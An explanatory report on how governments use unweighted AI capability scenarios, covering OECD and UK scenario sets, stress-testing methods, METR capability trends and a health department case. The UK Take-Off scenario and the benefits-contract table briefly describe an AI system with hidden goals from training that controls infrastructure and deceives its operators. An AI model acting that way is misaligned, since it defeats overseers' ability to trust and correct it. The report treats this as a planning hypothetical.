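# Planning AI policy across a range of capability scenarios

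## What capability scenarios are and why governments publish them without probabilities

A capability scenario describes what artificial intelligence (AI) systems could plausibly do by a given date, without predicting that they will. Governments and international bodies publish sets of these scenarios for officials who must settle budgets, laws and staffing now without knowing how fast the technology will advance. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), concluded in February that nobody could yet rule out a plateau at roughly the existing level of capability, systems that broadly surpass humans, or two paths in between. In June, the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) set out five scenarios, ranging from a slowdown to AI that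 outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Neither body estimated which of its scenarios was most likely.

Take a labour ministry that has to decide on the size of a retraining programme. In the mildest British scenario AI displaces mainly junior staff who carry out routine work, and in the most extreme one displacement is widespread. A programme built for the first would be swamped in the second, and one built for the second would stand half empty in the first. Waiting to see has its own cost. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, point out that retraining capacity and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. (Language models drafted most of that study's text, under the direction of its four human authors.)

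### The terms

A forecast states what will happen or how probable each outcome is. For example, the median forecast in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers was that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The British scenario in which AI overtakes experts from 2029 is not a forecast, although it names a year. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 report by the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, describes the difference as largely one of confidence: people write scenarios where they have less basis for forecasting, and scenarios tend to cover more variables at once.

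An unweighted range is a set of scenarios published without probabilities, such as the OECD's or Britain's. *3.1. Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, includes an argument that a range with probabilities would need a new name, somewhere between scenario and forecast.

Authors usually justify leaving out probabilities by appealing to deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would produce them. AI researchers are in this state when they disagree about whether larger models will keep getting more capable. i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty* (2017) defines it practically, as a situation in which people can list the plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. The Government Office for Science reserves the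 term for cases where even the range of possibilities is unknown. Under that definition, a list of five futures may not include the one that occurs.

The remaining terms concern what planners do with a range. The examples are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | The gap between what a policy achieves in a scenario and what the best policy for that scenario would have achieved | A regulator hires 50 model testers, progress accelerates, and 200 would have caught more dangerous systems |
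| Robust measure | A measure that performs acceptably in most or all scenarios, though it may be best in none | A government team able to test new AI models |
| No-regret measure | A measure worth its cost whichever scenario comes about | Repairing known software flaws in hospitals, which attackers already exploit |
| Signpost | An observable quantity or event that shows which scenario is unfolding | The length of software task that an AI system can finish alone |
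| Trigger | A level of a signpost at which officials have agreed in advance to start an action | Once systems finish projects of several weeks alone, ministries reopen every plan that assumes slow progress |
| Policy stress test | Checking a plan against each scenario to find where it fails | Running an unemployment fund through all five British scenarios to see when the money runs out |

The name "no-regret" is slightly misleading. Such a measure has a net benefit in every scenario, but some other policy might have done better in one of them, so its regret in the technical sense can be well above zero.

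A stress test can be done without a computer model. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) holds a situation fixed (who acts, with what data, under whose oversight) and raises the AI system's role in three steps. In the first, a human keeps substantive control. In the second, the system takes over a bounded task and a person reviews the output. In the third, the system has standing authority to act with little review. At each step, the tester reads the university's existing rules and looks for the point where they no longer link the activity to an accountable person.

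### Predicting first, or preparing first

Much policy analysis follows an order known as predict-then-act. Lempert, a specialist in decisions under deep uncertainty, describes it as three questions: what will future conditions be, what is the best near-term decision, and how sensitive is that decision to the conditions? The full method needs a probability for every future. The analyst multiplies each policy's result in each future by that future's probability, adds up the products for each policy, and recommends the policy with the highest total. In everyday use, officials prepare for the one or two futures they consider most likely.

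This works well when people agree on the odds. When they don't, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) predicts either gridlock, because the parties cannot agree on assumptions, or overconfidence, because they agree on assumptions that turn out to be wrong. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) says that advice based on predictions can also undermine trust in the experts who give it under these conditions. Both claims rest mainly on experience outside AI.

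Under the alternative, monitor-and-adapt, planners start from a proposed plan, stress-test it against many futures, and revise it where it fails. They then choose signposts to watch, agree on what will trigger a change, and adjust the plan when those triggers are met. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, sketches a version for ministries and courts that is meant to stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Certain capabilities or patterns of misuse would automatically trigger tighter access rules or an independent review. Xavier acknowledges not having tested the scheme.

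One weakness of monitor-and-adapt planning is that it assumes the signposts will move early enough for people to react. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of planning, but they concede that if AI reaches human level in the late 2020s, the most consequential decisions may have to be made before the evidence is available. The method also still requires some judgements of likelihood, because someone has to decide which futures are worth watching for and how much to spend on watching.

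### Why withhold the probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict progress to 2030. This uncertainty stems from the lack of an agreed model of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement to a few questions, including whether existing methods will scale and whether AI that does AI research would speed up further progress. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, answer these questions differently. They have no track record to compare, because the event they are predicting has not happened. An analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, cited in the RAND study, found that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts. Climate scientists made a similar argument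 much earlier. The IPCC's *2.2 Scenarios* states that probabilities "cannot be rigorously assigned" to the assumptions behind a scenario because the long-range future is too indeterminate.

A second worry is false precision. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey one year before. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after machines could do every task better than people. Different framings of the same question can also shift the answers by ten to 15 years. An official who saw only "2047" in a briefing would not know any of this. Lempert calls this danger "misplaced concreteness", which can blind decision-makers to surprise.

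Governments may also leave out probabilities because they would have to answer for them. If a government office put the chance of dangerous, uncontrolled AI by 2030 at 15 percent, journalists would ask the minister why the budget did not reflect it, and if it said 1 percent, campaigners would ask who had pressured the office. The evidence that this concern influences publishers is indirect. The British document includes the line "This is not a statement of policy", and the OECD's paper has a notice that it does not represent the official views of the organisation or its members. Leaving out the numbers gives only partial protection. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program observed that critics attack scenarios as unreasonable partly because they dislike the action the scenarios would imply, and that no authority can settle whether a scenario is plausible.

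It is also unclear what a scenario's probability would refer to. The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its scenarios so that departments could test policies against them, and it expects the real future to mix elements of several. A probability for one scenario would therefore describe a world in which the British government does nothing, and the five probabilities would have no reason to add up to 100 percent. Sarma and colleagues make a related complaint about forecasts in general, which is that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help an official judge whether a given action would change that chance. They would prefer conditional forecasts, which estimate how a particular action would change the trajectory.

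### Why publish them anyway

Officials still weight scenarios that are published without probabilities. An official who reads five scenarios and funds preparations for two has weighted them, and nobody else can inspect the weights. Those weights are likely to be biased because, as Scientia's profile *Dr Robert Lempert* describes, people embrace the predictions that best justify the solutions they already prefer. Published weights could also be wrong, but outsiders could dispute them.

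Choosing a range of scenarios also involves judging likelihood, because "plausible" already means "likely enough to include". The OECD's set, which rests on information up to October 2025, includes a scenario in which progress stalls. The British set has no such scenario. Even its lowest capability score stands for systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and its first key finding is that capabilities will continue to increase. That finding is a forecast, although the document disclaims forecasting. The forecast is probably sound, but it shows that the Government Office for Science knew enough to treat a stall as not worth planning for.

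If every scenario gets equal probability, the probability of a given outcome depends on how the range was divided into scenarios, even when nothing about AI has changed. A commenter on *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone who can do no better than give each of *n* outcomes a probability of 1/*n* has a legitimate distribution and can calculate with it. But equal weights give very rapid progress one chance in four in the OECD's set and one in five in Britain's. Britain's set also groups its five scenarios into three technological trajectories, and equal weights on those give one in three.

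The objection about costly precautions is harder to answer. Suppose a precaution costs £100 million and would prevent £10 billion of damage, but only if AI takes off. It is worth buying if the chance of take-off is above 1 percent, the cost divided by the loss. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent can therefore agree to buy it, so a rough published range would be enough to decide. Calling take-off "plausible" is not enough, because the word could cover 30 percent or 0.3 percent. Sarma and colleagues note that without probabilities, an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. They respond by looking for actions that have value across scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies two similar tests: whether a measure has value in many futures, and whether it protects against the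 most severe ones at low cost. Both approaches work well for measures that are cheap or broadly useful. They help much less with an expensive measure that is useful in only one scenario, which is where a probability would help most.

Some analysts are trying to assign probabilities to scenarios. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) attempts this in a field that has used scenarios without probabilities for decades. For AI, Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific arrival dates as weak ones. This suggests that analysts may be able to rank scenarios roughly well before they can rank them precisely.

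### Four responses to a range

Whether withholding probabilities does harm depends on how planners respond. They may delay, design policy for the central scenario and neglect the others (middle-case planning), select a favoured scenario, or build robust plans. A range may also have no effect. Parson (2008), in *Useful global-change scenarios*, found that the connection between climate scenarios and decisions had been "weak and indirect". Planners' responses can't be seen in the scenario documents, so the evidence has to come from budgets, laws and minutes, or from experiments. Ideally, it would include a comparison with planners who did have probabilities, since governments put off decisions for many other reasons.

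Stalling is easy to mistake for sensible patience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Xavier discusses, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in poor measures while acting late leaves people exposed. An agency that postpones a decision is practising monitor-and-adapt if it names the signpost that would reopen the decision, but it is stalling if it cites uncertainty without naming a signpost or setting a date.

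A government may mention every scenario in a strategy's introduction but still plan for the middle one, using staff numbers, revenue estimates and legal definitions that hold only in that case. Sarma and colleagues warn of this pull towards "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". It is probably stronger with Britain's three trajectories, which have an obvious centre, than with the OECD's four paths.

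Planners who pick a favourite scenario will probably pick one that suits their interests. A growth ministry would plan for the economic boom and a security agency for the loss of control. Both would cite the same publication, and both would want much the same policies as before it appeared. Concentrating on one scenario is more defensible when a department can give a reason for it, such as that its services would collapse only in that scenario.

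Robust planning needs the most proof because officials are most likely to claim that response. Good evidence would be a record of how a plan performed in each scenario, including those where it failed, and a resulting change to the plan. Triggers count if an official has the authority and money to act when one is reached.

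## Britain's five AI scenarios for 2030 and how departments use them

Officials quickly assembled Britain's first set of AI scenarios in 2023 so that it could inform the international AI Safety Summit that November. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is dated January 2024, but the office did not publish it until April 2025. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments contributed.

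The office used a technique called general morphological analysis, which works out which outcomes of several uncertain factors could occur together. It started with 27 uncertainties, ranging from limits on computing power to public sentiment, and grouped them into five factors: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use, and global cooperation. It then described two extreme outcomes for each factor. For capability, the low extreme was gradual improvement under human oversight, and the high extreme was a system that sets its own goals and improves itself. Two outcomes for each of five factors give 32 possible combinations.

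Judging 32 whole worlds would be hard, so the analysts compared the 40 possible pairs of outcomes instead. Rejecting one pair eliminates eight worlds, because the other three factors can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 ways. For example, if the analysts decided that fully open access and high safety could not coexist, they would drop all eight worlds with both. Thirteen worlds remained after the filtering, and experts then voted to help choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

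The experts voted for variety rather than likelihood, so the result doesn't show how likely each scenario is. Because there are only five scenarios, some factors also vary together. Both scenarios with open access scored 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with restricted access scored 4 or 5. If a policy failed only in the open-access scenarios, officials could not tell whether open access or poor safety caused the failure.

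### The 2026 set

By 2026 the first set of scenarios was out of date. In March 2024, leading models could complete software tasks of about four minutes around 50 percent of the time. By February 2026 they could complete 12-hour tasks at the same success rate, according to METR, an American organisation that measures AI capabilities. ChatGPT's weekly users quadrupled to about 800 million between mid-2024 and late 2025. The Government Office for Science cites both trends, and China's rise as a rival to the United States in AI, as reasons for rewriting all five scenarios.

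The new set scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5. The first set included the sixth, labour displacement, under "use", which mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
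| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 means the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, not zero, so people still use AI widely in Slow Burn. High scores are good news for security and bad news for displacement, which makes a row's total meaningless. (An annex to the same document gives Slow Burn's access score as 2.)

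In the Slow Burn scenario, AI systems write nearly all code and handle well-defined tasks as well as a competent human assistant, but they struggle with open-ended work. Businesses adopt them about as fast as factories adopted electricity in the early 20th century. Job losses are mostly among junior staff, so the welfare bill is manageable. But AI adds little to growth, so a finance ministry that budgeted for extra tax revenue from AI faces a shortfall.

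Open Frontier has the same capability level, but models anyone can download and modify have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Small firms benefit, and so do criminals, who can automate cyberattacks that run for weeks. Regulators have little control over the leading Chinese systems, which are the default in most of the world outside the United States and Europe.

In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI matches an average human at most cognitive tasks and can finish projects that would take an experienced person a month. People still supervise most of the work. Unemployment stays stable and the economy booms, but electricity grids and data centres can't keep up with demand, so organisations have to ration their use of AI.

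In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI systems are equally capable, but employers use them mainly to replace staff. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Unemployment rises to recession levels, income tax receipts fall as welfare spending rises, and most of the profits go to companies abroad. Two American firms supply the leading systems, which leaves Britain with little bargaining power.

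In the Take-Off scenario, AI that automates AI research has led to systems that, from 2029, outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Economic growth returns to post-war boom rates, while unemployment rises above recession levels. The leading system has picked up hidden goals during training and controls critical infrastructure. Ministers would have to decide whether to remove it from that infrastructure when the evidence looks reassuring only because the AI is deceiving its operators.

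AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other. A labour ministry that knew for certain how capable AI would be in 2030 would therefore still need to know how employers would use it and who would own it.

The office explains most of its changes from the first set. It renamed AI Disappoints as Slow Burn because AI no longer seemed likely to disappoint outright. It renamed AI 'Wild West' as Open Frontier and cut its capability score from 3 to 1 so that it would represent a slowdown. AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy, and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopt it. Take-Off merges two overlapping scenarios about very advanced AI. Augmented Growth is new. The office had deliberately left out any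 largely favourable scenario in 2023, and it added this one to balance risks with opportunities.

With these changes, access and security no longer always move in opposite directions, because Take-Off combines restricted access with poor security. But the changes also left the 2026 set without an equivalent of the 2023 scenario that combined the maximum capability score with a safety score of 4. A department that wants to prepare for very rapid progress with well-controlled AI has to write that scenario itself. The 2026 set also lacks a scenario in which organisations are slow to adopt highly capable AI, although the office acknowledges that this could happen.

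### No likelihoods and no British policy

The scenarios have no likelihoods attached and include no response by the British government, and both choices shape how departments can use them. The office called the second choice "policy off" in the first set. If a scenario already included a national retraining scheme, a department testing such a scheme would count its effects twice.

The office concedes that its assumption of no government action until 2030 is implausible. The assumption is also hard to apply consistently. In Augmented Growth, the European Union and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed on safety standards for AI, and AI has transformed public services. Both developments would require decisions by British ministers. A health official who uses this scenario to test a plan for bringing AI into hospitals will be testing it in a world where hospitals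 already use AI.

### Backcasting, stress testing and shocks

The office recommends three exercises, and the Government Office for Science gave the fullest instructions for them with its first set.

Backcasting starts from a future that officials want and works backwards. A team writes a short description of its preferred 2030, or rewrites each scenario to include the outcomes it hopes to achieve there. It then fills in a timeline from 2030 to the present, asking at each point what would have to be in place. Next, it links steps that depend on each other, separates those it controls from those it can only influence, and marks any that would help in several scenarios. Teams work backwards because people who start from today tend to assume that today's conditions are permanent.

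For a policy stress test, the team states a proposal in the form "that we do X to achieve Y" and draws a grid with one column for each scenario. It answers four questions in every column:

- What makes the policy easier or harder to deliver?
- Is it a success or a failure in 2030, and why?
- Who benefits, and who is worse off?
- What would the team have to start, stop, change or continue now for the policy to work?

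The team then looks across the whole grid for actions it needs to take soon and developments it should track. The office also encourages departments to ask how they would know which future was approaching. This invites them to choose signposts, but the office does not set trigger levels for them.

The shocks exercise covers events that the scenarios leave out. A shock can be a policy that fails when everyone expected it to work, a trend that stops, or something nobody expected. In one of the office's examples, safety checks on AI systems fail because nobody can test a very general system in every use. Officials ask how the shock would change conditions in each scenario, whether they could respond, and whether it would make each scenario more or less likely. The last question is odd because the office gives no likelihoods for the scenarios, so a team can say that a shock makes Take-Off more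 likely but has no starting estimate from the office to adjust.

### An illustration: AI for disability benefits

In this invented example, the government proposes a seven-year contract with one American company for an AI system that would draft decisions on disability benefit claims. An official would sign each decision. The aim is to cut the average wait from 15 weeks to five.

| Scenario | What helps or hinders | Result in 2030 | Who is worse off | Change to make now |
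|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI does the paperwork but not the sensitive judgements, and competition pushes prices down | Partial success: a ten-week wait, at well above the market price | Taxpayers | Add a right to leave the contract early |
| Open Frontier | Cheap downloadable models do the job nearly as well, and AI-assisted cyberattacks are common | Failure: an attack shuts down the service | Claimants whose medical records leak | Add a right to leave early, and keep staff who can decide claims by hand |
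| Augmented Growth | AI is reliable but computing power is scarce | Success: a five-week wait, if the contract reserves capacity | Officials whose own skills fade | Reserve capacity, and have staff practise without AI |
| Transformation Economy | High unemployment brings more claims, and two American firms dominate the market | Partial success: fast drafts, but a queue for signatures | Claimants in the queue | Secure guaranteed access, and plan to hire more officials |
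| Take-Off | AI outperforms officials at the work and may have hidden goals | Apparent success: the target is met, but officials sign whatever they receive | People whom the system wrongly refuses | Have staff decide a random sample of claims without AI |

Keeping a team that can decide claims by hand is a robust measure. The team could run the service after a cyberattack, keep its skills when AI does most of the work, and check a sample of decisions in the Take-Off scenario.

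The contract's length is harder to decide. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier the government wants to leave for a cheaper supplier, but in Transformation Economy it wants its access guaranteed for years. A right to leave that only the government can use would cover both cases, but the supplier would charge for it. Suppose this right costs £10 million and saves £40 million in either Slow Burn or Open Frontier, but nothing in the other three scenarios. It is then worth buying if the combined probability of those two scenarios is more than 25 percent. The official procedure helps the team identify this choice but doesn't include a method for making it.

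### The health department's three scenarios

The Government Office for Science describes only one department's use of the scenarios, that of the Department of Health and Social Care. The department's AI Futures Deep Dive project adapted them for hospitals, social care and the wider health system.

The department took high AI capability as its baseline and asked how Britain would deploy, govern and profit from advanced AI. It then gave four of the other uncertainties a meaning specific to health. Access meant whether the health system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and security meant whether rules can manage the risks without making Britain uncompetitive. Adoption covered how deeply AI enters the system and whether this builds British skills or ties hospitals to one supplier. Global cooperation covered whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it. The department did not include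 labour displacement among the four, though it did examine effects on the workforce.

Next, it selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to make conditions more extreme. It compared the three on the same points, including patients' experience, fairness, and the state of the health and care systems. Finally, it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible and what they would mean for care, and used the answers to refine the scenarios.

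A contract notice for what appears to be the same project helps explain the choice. The department awarded Frazer-Nash Consultancy £50,000 to identify two or three actions that would let the department deploy "transformative AI" effectively while protecting Britain's strategic autonomy, according to Stotles' *DHSC:FGO:AI Futures deep dive*, a copy of the notice on a procurement website. Scenarios in which AI progress slows were of little use for that task.

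There is a reasonable case for the selection. The office encourages departments to tailor the set, and a £50,000 budget allows a closer look at three scenarios than at five. A less convincing argument is that the department may as well concentrate on what it can control, since it can't influence how fast AI advances. It can still prepare for different rates of progress, as farmers plan for drought without controlling the rain.

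Testing only against faster scenarios can also be defended for some plans, such as protecting hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks, because faster progress is the harder test and a plan that survives it should survive a slowdown too. This defence fails for any plan that relies on AI to save money or staff time, because those savings are smallest when progress slows. In the benefits example, a team that tested the contract only against the health department's three scenarios would have found no reason to pay for a right to leave early.

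The stronger objection is that the department said it was keeping adoption as an open question but dropped the two scenarios with the lowest adoption scores. Those two score 1 and 3, while the three it kept score 4, 5 and 4. In both of the dropped scenarios, public attitudes also hold back some uses of AI in healthcare.

Slow adoption is a serious possibility for the National Health Service (NHS), because hospitals could have access to excellent AI long before they have the records to use it well. At a committee hearing published by the UK Parliament, members questioned a health minister about the government's ten-year plan, which aims to "make the NHS the most AI-enabled care system in the world". But HTN's *DHSC publishes impact statement on 10-Year Plan* (2026) reported that, according to the department's impact statement, the single patient record, which would bring each patient's information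 together, will take several years.

The selection therefore gave a slowdown no weight in the test, though the department disclosed what it had dropped. This was a sensible way to ask what the NHS would need if AI became transformative. It would be inadequate as a test of the ten-year plan, because the plan could also fail if AI progress or adoption were slow. The department could reduce the problem with little extra work by testing its two or three final actions against Slow Burn and against a scenario of its own in which AI is highly capable but hospitals can't adopt it.

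This also differs from middle-case planning, because the department kept the most extreme scenario and discarded the mild end of the range. That suggests officials given an unweighted range don't always plan for the middle, though one project with a brief about transformative AI is weak evidence of how departments behave in general.

### Whether the scenarios have changed a decision

There is no clear public evidence that either set has changed a government decision. The office says that departments have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them, but its one case study describes only the method. It includes none of the actions the health department was looking for, nor any plan that failed in a scenario or any budget or policy that changed as a result. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a trade-press article on the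 new set, adds no examples. Outside government, analysts have tried matching crises to the five scenarios in a pilot, which shows that the set is usable but not that ministers act on it.

Searches of committee evidence and written parliamentary questions turn up no such decision either. In December 2025, a member of Parliament asked what the government was doing to create an AI strategy across departments, the kind of planning the scenarios are meant to support. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The same source shows that two months earlier, Narayan had answered a question about transformative AI and strategic competition by citing the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

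The scenarios may have influenced departments in ways outsiders can't see, because departments rarely publish the drafts and minutes that would reveal a change of mind. The June 2026 set is also less than six months old, so departments have had little time to alter a budget or a bill. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the first set, which has been public since April 2025 and which the office says departments were already using.

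## The OECD's four trajectories and Canada's security workshop

The OECD's range starts lower than Britain's, because it includes a future in which AI stops improving. For each of four scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues estimated the longest task an AI system could complete at least half the time in mid-2030. They measured a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. They also described how much human help the system would still need.

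| Scenario | Software task | Task using a computer | What people still do | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | 3 minutes | Write detailed prompts, supply context and review the output | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | 2 days | 3 hours | Define the task, guide the work and review important decisions | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
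| Progress continues | 24 days | More than a month | Set the goal and the limits | The steady doubling of computer chips' power |
| Progress accelerates | More than a month | More than a month | Collaborate where necessary, while the system revises its own strategy | The cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster and faster |

The days in the table are calendar days, based on a month of 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends. Twenty-four days are therefore 576 hours of work, or more than 14 weeks for someone who works 40 hours a week. The paper's summary describes the same scenario as one in which AI does jobs that take a person about a month. An official who relies on the summary may plan for tasks about a third as long as the figures imply.

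These lengths come from extending the trend in 2025 measurements in four ways. For software, the starting point was 137 minutes, and the length had been doubling every seven months. If progress stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress continues at the same pace, it doubles about eight times by mid-2030. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before, so there are only four or five by then. If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so there are about 15. The OECD paper calls the 10 percent figure "relatively arbitrary". At 30 percent, the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3 percent, in 2034.

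All four scenarios assume that AI keeps its present mix of strengths and weaknesses. Eight variants relax this assumption. In one, AI becomes very good at digital work while robots hardly improve, which would matter to a ministry that hopes to use robots in care homes.

### What nine experts expected

Hobbs and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the scenarios because of uncertainties such as whether training in step-by-step reasoning will help much outside mathematics and coding. They add that the scenarios could follow one another. If AI advanced rapidly until 2027 and then reached a plateau, it would be hard to say which scenario's probability should include that future.

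The authors interviewed nine experts, eight at universities and one at Britain's AI Security Institute. The performance the experts expected in 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, but they all considered a wide range plausible. Some thought AI could reach human level or beyond by 2030, while others doubted it would do so even within decades. Some saw a stall as plausible. They also had low confidence about when particular capabilities would arrive.

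The paper doesn't report how many experts held each view. None of the eight interview questions asked for a probability, so it is unclear whether the experts could have given rough odds. Someone who can't predict a capability's arrival to within five years may still be sure that a stall is less likely than continued progress. The paper does report that the experts expected the middle of the range. A ministry inclined to plan for the middle case could cite that passage, although the paper urges policymakers to consider every scenario.

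### How the range has aged

In the OECD's stall trajectory, AI can complete software tasks of up to four hours in 2030, a figure that was out of date before the paper appeared. By early January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks of four hours 50 minutes about half the time, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. The 12-hour result that Britain cited when it rewrote its scenarios came in February, the month the OECD published its paper.

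These measurements are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour result. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though even the downward shift would leave the 12-hour result above five hours.

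Some doublings also represent more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute software tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If the same holds for general computer use, where the OECD's starting point was under two minutes, the first few doublings would represent little progress.

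The change is larger on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the month the OECD's evidence ends, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in November 2026. Agents still fall short on most projects, but their performance has not plateaued.

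Progress also seems to have sped up. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four capability measures show strong evidence of acceleration. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to three times (summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

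The newest data concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Hobbs and colleagues had cited weakening gains from larger pretraining runs as one reason a stall was plausible. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Using the figures for 13 models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) treats the data as confirmation that pretraining still works.

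The acceleration could be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item on a METR research note, reports that two broader capability indices show no matching break. These objections matter for choosing between the faster scenarios, but they don't support a stall at the 2025 level, because models would still have advanced even if OpenAI was only catching up.

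The experts in the OECD's paper expected faster progress in mathematics and programming than in open-ended work whose results are hard to check, and later evidence has so far supported them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful.

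### Repairing a range

In the stall scenario, AI progress stops near its 2025 level. AI has since passed that level, but investment could still collapse or electricity run short, and AI might then stay at its 2027 level until 2030. Planners should therefore keep a stall scenario but start it from the newest measurements.

Next, the planner should look for decisions that depended on the old floor. Suppose a labour ministry put off a retraining law because classrooms would stand half empty if AI stayed at its 2025 level. That reason has gone. Slow adoption could still leave the classrooms half empty, however, so the ministry needs a scenario for that as well. (The British health department's decision to set aside the slower scenarios was different, since no evidence had ruled them out.)

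In "Progress slows", AI can handle software tasks of up to two days, or 48 hours, in mid-2030, only two doublings from the 12 hours of February 2026. At the OECD's own seven-month doubling time, AI would reach that level in April 2027, more than three years early. "Progress continues", which looked like the upper middle of the range, would then be near the bottom.

Evidence against a stall also makes the faster scenarios more likely, and a planner with starting weights can work out by how much. An official might start by giving each of the four scenarios 25 percent. She then judges that the chance of seeing the progress of 2026 was zero in a stall, 10 percent if progress was slowing, 30 percent if it was continuing and 60 percent if it was accelerating. Her new weights are zero, 10, 30 and 60 percent. If she had crossed out the stall and weighted the other three equally, she would have given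 acceleration only a third, much less than the 60 percent her own judgement implies.

Forecasts with probabilities also go out of date, but forecasters can tell when they do. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the leading model would manage 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure would be above 15 hours. After the 12-hour result a few weeks later, she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Publishers of unweighted ranges could get a similar warning by deciding in advance when a range expires, such as when AI exceeds the lowest scenario's 2030 figure. For the OECD's software tasks, that condition would have been met before publication. Climate researchers have also retired an outdated scenario, but AI planners may have only months to notice that one of theirs is out of date.

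### Canada's security workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a one-day workshop. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota that CIGI published in 2026, describes the scenarios and the discussion.

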